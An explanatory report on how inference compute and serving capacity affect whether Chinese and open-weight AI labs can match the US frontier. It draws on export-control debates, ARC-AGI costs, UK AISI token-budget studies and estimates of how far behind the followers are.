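# Inference compute and serving capacity as limits on matching frontier AI capability

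## What is the difference between showing a capability and serving it?

Inference, the running of a trained AI model to produce output, takes computing power on specialised chips. AI developers have very unequal numbers of these chips, and American companies have the most. US export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy, yet their models have come within a few months of the strongest American ones on broad tests. How much the shortage matters depends on what counts as matching the frontier. Producing an impressive result makes very different demands on a lab's chips from providing the same ability every day to anyone who wants to pay for it.

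### Training, inference and open weights

A large language model such as Claude, GPT or Kimi is essentially an enormous collection of numbers called weights, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but a developer largely finishes it before release. Inference, which means running the trained model, continues for as long as anyone uses it.

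Providers measure and price model use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. A model writes its output one token at a time, and the chips have to run the model again for each new token. A short factual answer may take a few hundred tokens, but a hard problem can take millions, because models do better when they write out long reasoning first, make many attempts and keep the best, or split the work among many copies acting as agents. The computing power used on a single task in these ways is called test-time compute, and the limit on it is called the token budget.

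When training fixed most of what a model could do, inference compute mainly determined how many people could use it. With test-time compute, it also partly determines how well the model does on a given task. A shortage of chips could therefore reduce both the quality of a lab's best results and the number of customers it can serve.

Developers also differ in whether they release a model's weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, and customers use the models through an app or a programming interface. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and customise the model. These are called open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few releases qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open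 Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open models and found none that came with the full data recipe. Someone who only wants to run a model doesn't need the training data or code, but does need chips, and Fortune (2026) pointed out at Kimi K3's launch that companies wanting to host an open model have to rent them from a cloud provider.

The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date and the labs that build them. In December 2026 those labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Followers are labs whose best models reach a level of capability after the frontier does. They include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen models) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM models). All four are Chinese and publish their models' weights.

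*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was 93 days behind an earlier Claude model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Export controls do not explain Ergo's lag, because Amazon is an American company. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Amazon and three other American companies planned to spend $650 billion between them in a single year.

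The lag varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at four months for the first part of 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Labs may also have reached these scores privately before releasing anything, as Raschka notes, so public dates can overstate or understate the lag. Index scores, such as those from Artificial Analysis and Epoch, don't measure how many people can use a model at once.

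### Three grades of matching

The lowest grade is a demonstration, a result that a lab shows once, such as a record benchmark score or the solution to an open problem. Nobody outside the lab needs to be able to repeat it, and it does not much matter whether the run took an hour or a week.

A limited service gives only a few users access to a capability. When Anthropic announced a preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026, it judged the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for a public release. It gave access to selected companies so that they could repair their systems. Mythos was still restricted in July, when Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia urged Anthropic to open it to everyone, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was security, but a lab with too few chips to serve more customers could end up with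 much the same arrangement.

A mass service is available to many users, even at busy times, at good speed and a price they will pay. This takes serving capacity, meaning enough tokens per second, delivered fast enough to each user. A developer can have a strong model without having that capacity. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because, as TechNode (2026) reported, demand had brought its cluster close to its limit.

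A lab may be able to demonstrate a capability without being able to serve it widely, as some invented round numbers show. Suppose a well-supplied lab has a cluster that can generate a million tokens per second, and a follower has a tenth of that. A problem with a budget of one billion tokens takes the large cluster about 17 minutes and the small one a little under three hours. This difference hardly matters for a demonstration. Now suppose a million customers each want 100,000 tokens a day. Even if demand were spread evenly over the day, they would need about 1.16 million tokens per second, slightly more than the large cluster can generate. The small cluster could serve about 86,000 of them, and fewer in practice because people tend to work at the same hours.

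A follower can wait out a compute shortage when demonstrating a capability, but not when serving it to many users. A demonstration needs a total amount of compute, which a lab can accumulate by running for longer or by temporarily taking chips from other work. A mass service has to generate tokens as fast as customers request them, and capacity left idle at 3 a.m. can't be saved for noon.

The follower's delay in matching a demonstration depends on the token budget, however. If the budget rises from a billion tokens to a trillion, the large cluster needs about 12 days and the small one about 116. The follower is then 104 days behind on that one result, almost three and a half months, even if its model is just as good. That is not far short of the average lag that Epoch AI measured. This calculation assumes that the work splits neatly across all the chips, which a long chain of reasoning does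 not. Inference compute can therefore limit a demonstration too, if the frontier's best results come from very large budgets or if the value of the result lies in getting it first.

A limited service falls between showing a capability and serving it widely. A lab can keep the number of users within what its chips can support, in large part by charging more, but also by choosing its customers. A few dozen clients with very large token budgets may use as much capacity as a large number of casual users.

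### The claim that the American advantage lies in deployment

Lennart Heim, who led the compute team at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, made the best-known version of the argument that chips matter more for serving a capability than for showing it. He published it as *Chinese AI Will Match America's* in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 29 April 2025, and RAND republished it on 2 May as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*.

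Heim forecast that China would likely match American model capabilities within the year. He did not think this would show that export controls had failed, because controls have less effect on a single training run than on a whole industry. He compared the situation to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still build one flagship product but cannot build many, has higher unit costs, and has little capacity left to try out new products. Even in the United States, AI companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less compute overall can still train a competitive model. On Heim's account, it cannot support many frontier companies, train many large models at once, or deploy models on the American scale.

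Heim then argued that if AI systems are a kind of virtual employee, the number an economy can put to work depends directly on its compute. He estimated that the United States had roughly ten times China's capacity and concluded that it could deploy proportionally more AI workers, with gains that would compound over time. (The chart in the RAND version shows shares of 77% and 12%, which is closer to six to one.) He left open whether training would stay within China's reach, writing that the controls might eventually constrain it more as well if training clusters kept growing.

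The forecast was somewhat early, since in April 2026 Chan still placed China's top models several months or more behind. But the argument requires only a small gap in capability and a large gap in serving capacity, and the disputed condition is the second.

The controls restrict China's imports of advanced AI chips, its purchases of chipmaking equipment, and its use of leading foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US government has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies do their computing.

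Others think the chip shortage limits Chinese labs more than Heim allowed. Venkat Somala, in *Ban the H20*, argued that the export controls concentrated on training hardware and overlooked inference compute, which was becoming a driver of AI progress in its own right. On that view, a lab with too few inference chips falls behind in capability as well as in serving customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis went further in July 2026 and wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recalled that claim when Kimi K3 came out days later. K3 came close to the best American models but still fell short of them, which gives both sides some support.

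### The case that the chip gap matters little

Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the most forceful case for the opposing view in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was arguing for the right to sell chips to China, so he had an interest in the outcome. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of fairly ordinary hardware, of a kind abundant in China. In his view, a country needs only enough compute for the purpose, which China already had, and China could make up for less efficient chips by connecting more of them because it had energy to spare. His main argument was that most progress in AI had come from better algorithms. He put the yearly gain from Moore's law at about 25%, and said good computer science could still improve performance tenfold.

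Patel replied that there is no threshold. He said any additional compute helps, and a million AI hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand. This is Heim's point about virtual employees applied to hackers, and Huang's answers mostly missed it. A threshold makes sense for training or demonstrating a model, but little sense for a mass service, where each additional customer needs more tokens. Huang's remark about connecting more chips is relevant to serving, but it holds only if factories can produce enough of them, and he said little about that beyond the word "millions". ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* added that compute able to train a frontier model and compute able to serve one are different things, so neither side can settle as much as it would like by citing a national total.

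Huang also made concessions he did not seem to notice. He said that Chinese researchers write such clever algorithms because they are limited in compute, and the economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, took this as an admission that undid the rest of Huang's argument. Three months later Huang told Axios that many users would keep paying for closed services because of their convenience, reliability and stronger performance, which is close to Heim's position.

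Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, makes a better case against Heim in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, because he shares Heim's premise that the advantage goes to whoever deploys AI most effectively. He disagrees about who that is. By his figures, the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use, and many are small enough to run on a customer's own machines. He told DW that the controls had made Chinese labs "more creative and efficient". If he is right, Heim can't infer ten times the workers from ten times the compute, because a follower whose model needs fewer calculations per token gets more work out of each chip.

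Another reply is that labs can release open weights and let other companies serve their models. When Moonshot publishes a model, Chan told Scientific American, it can draw on computing capacity that other companies have already built, and their data centres become part of its distribution system. Sam Bresnick (2026) made the same point as a warning to Washington in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Chan disagrees with Heim only in part, because he accepts that Chinese labs are short of compute. He sees efficiency, open weights and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as their ways of coping with the shortage.

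If Heim is right, a follower should need much longer to match a frontier service than to match a frontier score, and the shortage of serving capacity should show up as waiting lists, tight usage limits, slow output or high prices. If Graylin and Chan are right, cheaper tokens and chips owned by others should close most of that gap soon after the weights are released. Part of the disagreement is over whose capacity to count. An American firm can offer Kimi's capability on rented Nvidia chips without using Moonshot's own cluster.

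## How much does capability depend on compute spent at the time of use?

A follower with few chips falls far behind in matching a demonstration only if the result requires a very large token budget. Using a hundred times more tokens greatly improves results on some tasks and does almost nothing on others. The gain depends mostly on the kind of task and how good the model already is, and partly on how the lab uses the tokens.

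### One long attempt or many short ones

A lab can spend more compute on a task by letting the model work longer on a single attempt, reasoning in writing and correcting mistakes as it goes, or by running many separate attempts and picking an answer at the end. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call the first approach sequential scaling (many researchers say "serial") and the second parallel scaling. Some methods combine the two, such as tree-of-thought, in which the model branches partway through and develops several lines of reasoning. The choice affects speed as well as quality. The steps of a single attempt must run in order because each builds on the one before, while a lab with enough chips can run a thousand separate attempts in about the time that one takes.

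A short calculation gives the value of parallel attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a task independently has a probability p = 2% of success, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, 50 give about 64% and 200 give about 98%. Returns then diminish, and getting from 98% to 99.9% would take roughly 140 more attempts. When p is small, an even chance of success takes about 0.7/p attempts, which is 35 at 2% and 350 at 0.2%.

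This also helps explain why accuracy on a benchmark often rises by about the same number of points each time compute grows tenfold. If the problems range from easy to nearly impossible, with values of p spread evenly over several powers of ten, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve a similar number of new problems. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the same relationship from a more general model of reasoning.

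In practice, the formula overestimates how many problems repeated attempts will solve, because copies of a model share the same training and tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, averaged over a benchmark. If each attempt has a 2% chance on every problem, 50 attempts at each will solve 64% of them. If a tenth of the problems have a 20% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts at each will solve only 10% of the problems, and further attempts will add nothing.

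The formula also gives only the chance that at least one attempt is right. Two hundred attempts at p = 2% produce about four right answers and 196 wrong ones, which then have to be told apart. That is easy if a program must pass a set of tests or a proof checker can verify the argument. But if the check wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten, about 20 wrong answers pass along with the four right ones. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one.

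### The o3 result and what it would cost now

OpenAI demonstrated parallel sampling in December 2024 with a preview of its reasoning model o3. The model attempted ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that people find easy and on which OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had scored only 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens, or about 57 million per puzzle, and the smaller one used 33.5 million in total, so the 12-point gain took roughly 170 times the compute. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the larger run cost $4,560 per puzzle and the smaller one $26, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5.

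The o3 run also shows that repeated attempts at a puzzle are far from independent. If a puzzle had counted as solved whenever any of six independent attempts got it right, a score of 75.7% would imply that a single attempt succeeded about 21% of the time. At that rate, 1,024 attempts would solve practically every puzzle, yet o3 still missed one in eight with that many. It may have produced right answers that it failed to select, since ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system searched. On a separate public set, o3 failed about 9% of the puzzles even at the high setting, although people find those puzzles straightforward.

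OpenAI trained the o3 preview that set the record on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and it never sold that version. The o3 it released to customers in April 2025 scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium, The Decoder reported.

The cost of such a score has since fallen sharply. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 per puzzle at its lowest effort setting, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. That is about 6,800 times cheaper than the big o3 run. Maximum effort raised the score by 4.5 points to 92.5% for $2.33 per puzzle, about three and a half times the cost. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 at a negligible cost per task.

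ARC-AGI-3, the current version, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% for about $19,000 with another. A harness is the software that connects the model to the games and manages its memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. On the games that Astra solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the second harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same effect with the company's previous model.

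More reasoning can even lower the total cost. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% for nearly $50,000 with no extra reasoning and 62.7% for about half that at maximum effort, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. Models with the same score can also differ in cost. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its Intelligence Index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. These figures are prices rather than measurements of compute, but they suggest that a lab's total spending on a task predicts the result poorly unless the model and the harness stay the same.

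### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, held those things fixed in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., June 2026). The researchers were worried that ordinary tests stop models too early, so a low score may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

The study covered 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, and seven benchmarks, though only two models were tested on all seven. Six models, three successive ones each from Anthropic and OpenAI, were tested on the five main benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of problems in real software projects, and FrontierMath of expert-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam asks specialist questions from many disciplines, and HealthBench grades answers in medical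 conversations against physicians' criteria. The data for the other two benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, came from earlier AISI tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden string by exploiting a flaw, and the other is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

Each model made five attempts at each task. The token cap per attempt ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. The caps count tokens read as well as written, so an agent that rereads a 100,000-token history at each of 100 steps uses 10 million tokens even if it writes very little. Whenever the history exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

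The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the researchers gave credit if any of them was right. On the five main benchmarks, they ran every task both with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct, for a total of ten attempts per task. A separate model ended an attempt when the answers kept repeating.

The table gives the results for the main benchmarks, averaged over the six models. The gain is the improvement when the budget rises from the top of the usual range to the study's cap. The last two columns compare one attempt that uses the whole capped budget with ten attempts that split it.

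| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | One attempt | Ten sharing the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
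| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large but imprecisely measured. McFadyen and colleagues give ranges of about ±11 points for FrontierMath and ±10 for Humanity's Last Exam. They used only twelve public FrontierMath problems, so each is worth more than eight points, and newer models may have been trained on some of them.

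The gain on TerminalBench was small, but the cap there was only about 1.4 times the top of the usual range, compared with ten times for FrontierMath and 78 times for Humanity's Last Exam. Per tenfold increase in tokens, the gain was around 12 points for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero for HealthBench. The TerminalBench figure is extrapolated from a small increase in tokens, but it is consistent with the study's finding that all six models were still improving at the cap. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag exercises were also still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

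Many attempts stopped long before they used up their token budget. Without feedback, 94% of attempts on FrontierMath and 98% on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a sizeable share of attempts, about a third, exhausted the budget. A larger budget doesn't help a model that keeps repeating its answer, at least with a harness this simple. The researchers deliberately used general methods and regard their results as a lower bound on what more elaborate methods could achieve.

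### Newer models get more from large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues separated the progress between model generations into reach (how many tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens it writes to do so). Most of the progress was in reach and reliability. They estimated that, from the oldest model to the newest, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag exercises and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro.

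Efficiency improved less evenly. The newest models wrote about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag exercises they could solve. They wrote about a third fewer on TerminalBench, and there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. So on the hardest mathematics, newer models mostly solved problems that earlier models could not, rather than solving the same problems with fewer tokens.

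Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, but only on some benchmarks. The trend was very strong on the capture-the-flag exercises and fairly strong on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where long exploration helps. It was weak or absent on the other three. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A test with a small token budget can therefore make two generations look closer together than they are, especially on tasks where budgets matter.

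This limits how far compute can stand in for a better model. In the formula, a better model has a higher p on problems the weaker model can sometimes solve, and a p above zero on some that the weaker model can never solve. More attempts can make up for the first difference but not the second.

### When parallel attempts pay

The researchers reanalysed the same attempts to estimate the results if a fixed total had been split across one, two, five or ten of them. At the cap, ten shorter attempts beat a single long one on all five benchmarks. The advantage was 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but under three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

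Several short attempts did better than one long attempt only once each short attempt had enough tokens to make progress. Ten attempts overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, between 5 and 10 million on TerminalBench, and more than 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Many short attempts suit questions that a model can answer from what it knows, but a software task takes a long run of steps to produce any answer.

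Even the large gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much smaller than the formula would give. The models' first submissions were right about 24% of the time. If all questions were equally hard, ten independent tries at that rate would solve about 94% of them. The ten attempts actually solved 61%, even though each attempt got more than one submission. Most of the gap is probably due to questions that a model gets wrong every time.

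The 28-point gain on HealthBench deserves more suspicion. HealthBench has no right answers, so for this comparison the researchers counted any response scoring above the median as a success, with a language model as the grader. When they checked that grader against two stronger ones, it scored 17% of responses too high by more than 0.2 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, and 18% too low. They concluded that these errors cancel out, but when a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes, the upward errors will tend to inflate the score, so some of the gain may be noise. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. By the same formula, ten attempts at that error rate would inflate the score by about half a point.

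Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and nine when it didn't. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success, perhaps because a model can test much of its own work there. All these scores are based on the best submission, which a user without an answer key can't identify. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission made without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then abandoned them. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

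Parallel attempts helped newer models less than older ones on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts of a million tokens each than with one attempt of ten million. The best models increasingly use a large token budget for one long attempt, which extra chips do little to speed up.

### Ord's argument about the spread of capability

If good results depend on the compute used to run a model, having the model is no longer enough to have the capability. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025). By October 2025, his *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* had softened some of the claims, saying that open-weight models would become only "somewhat" less important.

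Ord argues that a lab can use the chips that trained a model to run a great many copies of it afterwards, perhaps millions. If the next advance comes from spending 100 times more compute on each task instead of from a larger training run, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, so people would see them in demonstrations well before they changed the economy. Someone who steals the weights or downloads open ones still has to pay to run the model, which is now most of the cost. Users with more money also get better answers, and Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI was ceasing to be like Coca-Cola, which is the same for a president and for someone on the street.

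He made an important exception for someone who needs only a few good answers, such as information for obtaining a chemical or biological weapon. That person can use a very large amount of compute on each answer, so inference scaling makes more models dangerous in their hands. He also noted that returns often level off after compute has increased by a few orders of magnitude.

The AISI results support the argument for mathematics and cybersecurity, but not for all work. Ord expected the largest gains on tasks with many steps and tasks with objectively checkable answers. SWE-Bench Pro has both features, yet scores rose almost not at all beyond its usual token budget, which was already large. HealthBench scores levelled off at 16,000 tokens, so anyone who downloads a capable open model can probably get nearly all of its medical ability with little compute. Ord's hundredfold fall in the number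 of tasks the chips can handle also assumes that every task gets the larger budget, though he notes that users can save it for hard ones. If one task in a hundred gets 100 times the tokens, total use roughly doubles and the chips can handle about half as many tasks.

The AISI findings on reach also narrow Ord's exception for misuse. A bigger budget helps a model most on tasks it can already sometimes do, and the older models' FrontierMath scores levelled off early, below those of later models. Money spent on inference is therefore worth most to someone who already has a model near the frontier, including anyone who downloads a strong open-weight model. Someone with a model from two years earlier could spend a great deal and still fail.

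Ord also thought inference scaling would make chip export controls less effective, because a lab can spread inference over many ordinary data centres instead of using a single huge one. Somala, arguing against the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. They disagree because they focus on different effects. Smaller sites make computing harder for a government to monitor, while larger inference budgets raise the total number of chips a country needs. Export controls act mainly on that total, so Somala's argument about them is stronger.

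When Ord wrote, OpenAI was already charging ten times more for its most compute-intensive tier, but unequal access to any given level of ability seems to be temporary. An ARC score that cost $4,560 per puzzle in December 2024 cost under a dollar per puzzle about a year and a half later. Early access to new levels of ability remains expensive, and newer models continue to benefit from larger budgets.

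## Can a lab with little compute match the frontier in a demonstration?

Even a demanding benchmark run costs little. AISI's FrontierMath test allowed five attempts at each of twelve problems, with a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt, so each model used at most 600 million tokens. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, which it released in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At that price the whole run would cost no more than $2,400. The actual cost would be lower, because many attempts stop early and providers charge much less for cached input than for output. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, the maximum would be $9,000, which is still a small sum for a company that trains models with trillions of weights.

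The run would also be quick, since the small cluster in the earlier example, which generates 100,000 tokens per second, would produce 600 million in an hour and 40 minutes. If a follower scores below the frontier on a test like this, the price of running the test is not the reason, and independent testers often pay it anyway.

### How far behind the followers are

Published estimates of how far recent models lag behind the frontier range from about six weeks to seven months. Much of the spread comes from different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

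Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and leniently counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule the average lag was four months, but it would have been six if the open model's original score had to be higher. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

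For Chinese models, Epoch AI used the same index but counted two models as level if their scores were within one point. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from 4 to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Because the seven-month average covers an earlier period than the open-weight figure and uses a different rule, it doesn't show that Chinese models trail by three months more than open-weight models in general. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are themselves open-weight.

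On Raschka's measure, the lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. At release, its predecessor Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

Kimi K3's estimated lag behind the US frontier depends heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the Substack writer scaling01 (2026) put the lag at about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and at 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit K3. ECI adjusts for how hard each benchmark is and includes mathematics, where K3 is weaker.

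All these figures measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. The follower may need longer than that to reach today's frontier. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would take about 8.6 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's scores had been climbing faster than Moonshot's. The projection extends a fitted line, and Mythos' score on the index is an estimate.

Analysts also disagree about whether open models are catching up faster. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. DeepSeek took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. They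 concluded that the catch-up time halves with each era. Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly, from three months before October 2025 to four in early 2026. Both can be right, since a follower can quickly match the first model of an era while the frontier moves on to the next.

The lag in cybersecurity is at the upper end. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the earlier GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

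### What a lag leaves out

Estimates of how far a model lags the frontier usually ignore how many tokens each model needed to reach a score, so a follower that uses ten times as many tokens counts as having caught up. Epoch's index gives each model a single score regardless of effort setting, so GPT-5.2 is assigned 153.72 at both its lowest and highest effort.

Unequal budgets can distort a lag in either direction. If the frontier model had the larger budget, part of the lag comes from the budget and not from ability. It is also easy to understate the lag, because testers have allowed more tokens over time. The list of earlier tests that McFadyen and colleagues compiled includes FrontierMath runs capped at 100,000 tokens per problem and later ones capped at a million. A follower tested under the later cap looks closer to an old frontier score than it should, unless the testers also rerun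 the old model. Equal but small budgets can also mislead, because they hide the larger gains that newer models make from extra tokens.

AISI's comparison of cyber capabilities avoids most of this. Its researchers gave every model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

Runs with the same number of tokens can differ widely in cost, however. At list prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, a user of the Chinese models could have run them much longer. The newest Chinese models have less of a price advantage. Artificial Analysis put Kimi K3's cost at $0.94 per task on its index, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04. On a longer agentic test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured K3's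 cost at $10.57 per task, about ten times its predecessor's, partly because K3 wrote more tokens.

### Is the lag longer where compute per task matters more?

Kimi K3 did worst on FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks where larger budgets helped most in the AISI study. The Decoder reported that K3 scored about 39% on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. In the same week, K3 took first place on a web-design benchmark scored by human preference, where good taste matters more than long searching.

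The cyber results have a similar pattern. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months before it, but on the company network, where attacks take many steps and many tokens, it only got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also suggests that tokens matter a lot in this field. It reports that when researchers reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, this time with 10 million tokens, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. Some of that gain must come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

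The lag seems longer where test-time compute matters more, but a shortage of chips doesn't explain it. AISI gave GLM-5.2 the same 100 million tokens as its rivals. On average it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step attack and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan, but more tokens might not fix either weakness. AISI also repeated the short-task test on its full set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. If token budgets caused the lag, the twentyfold increase should have changed it.

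Tuning to public tests better explains at least part of the pattern. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and train on similar tasks, which they can't easily do with FrontierMath's private problems. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, and suspects that open-weight developers optimise harder for the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work. If this explanation is right, the short lag on coding indexes understates how far behind the followers are, and the longer lag in mathematics is more accurate.

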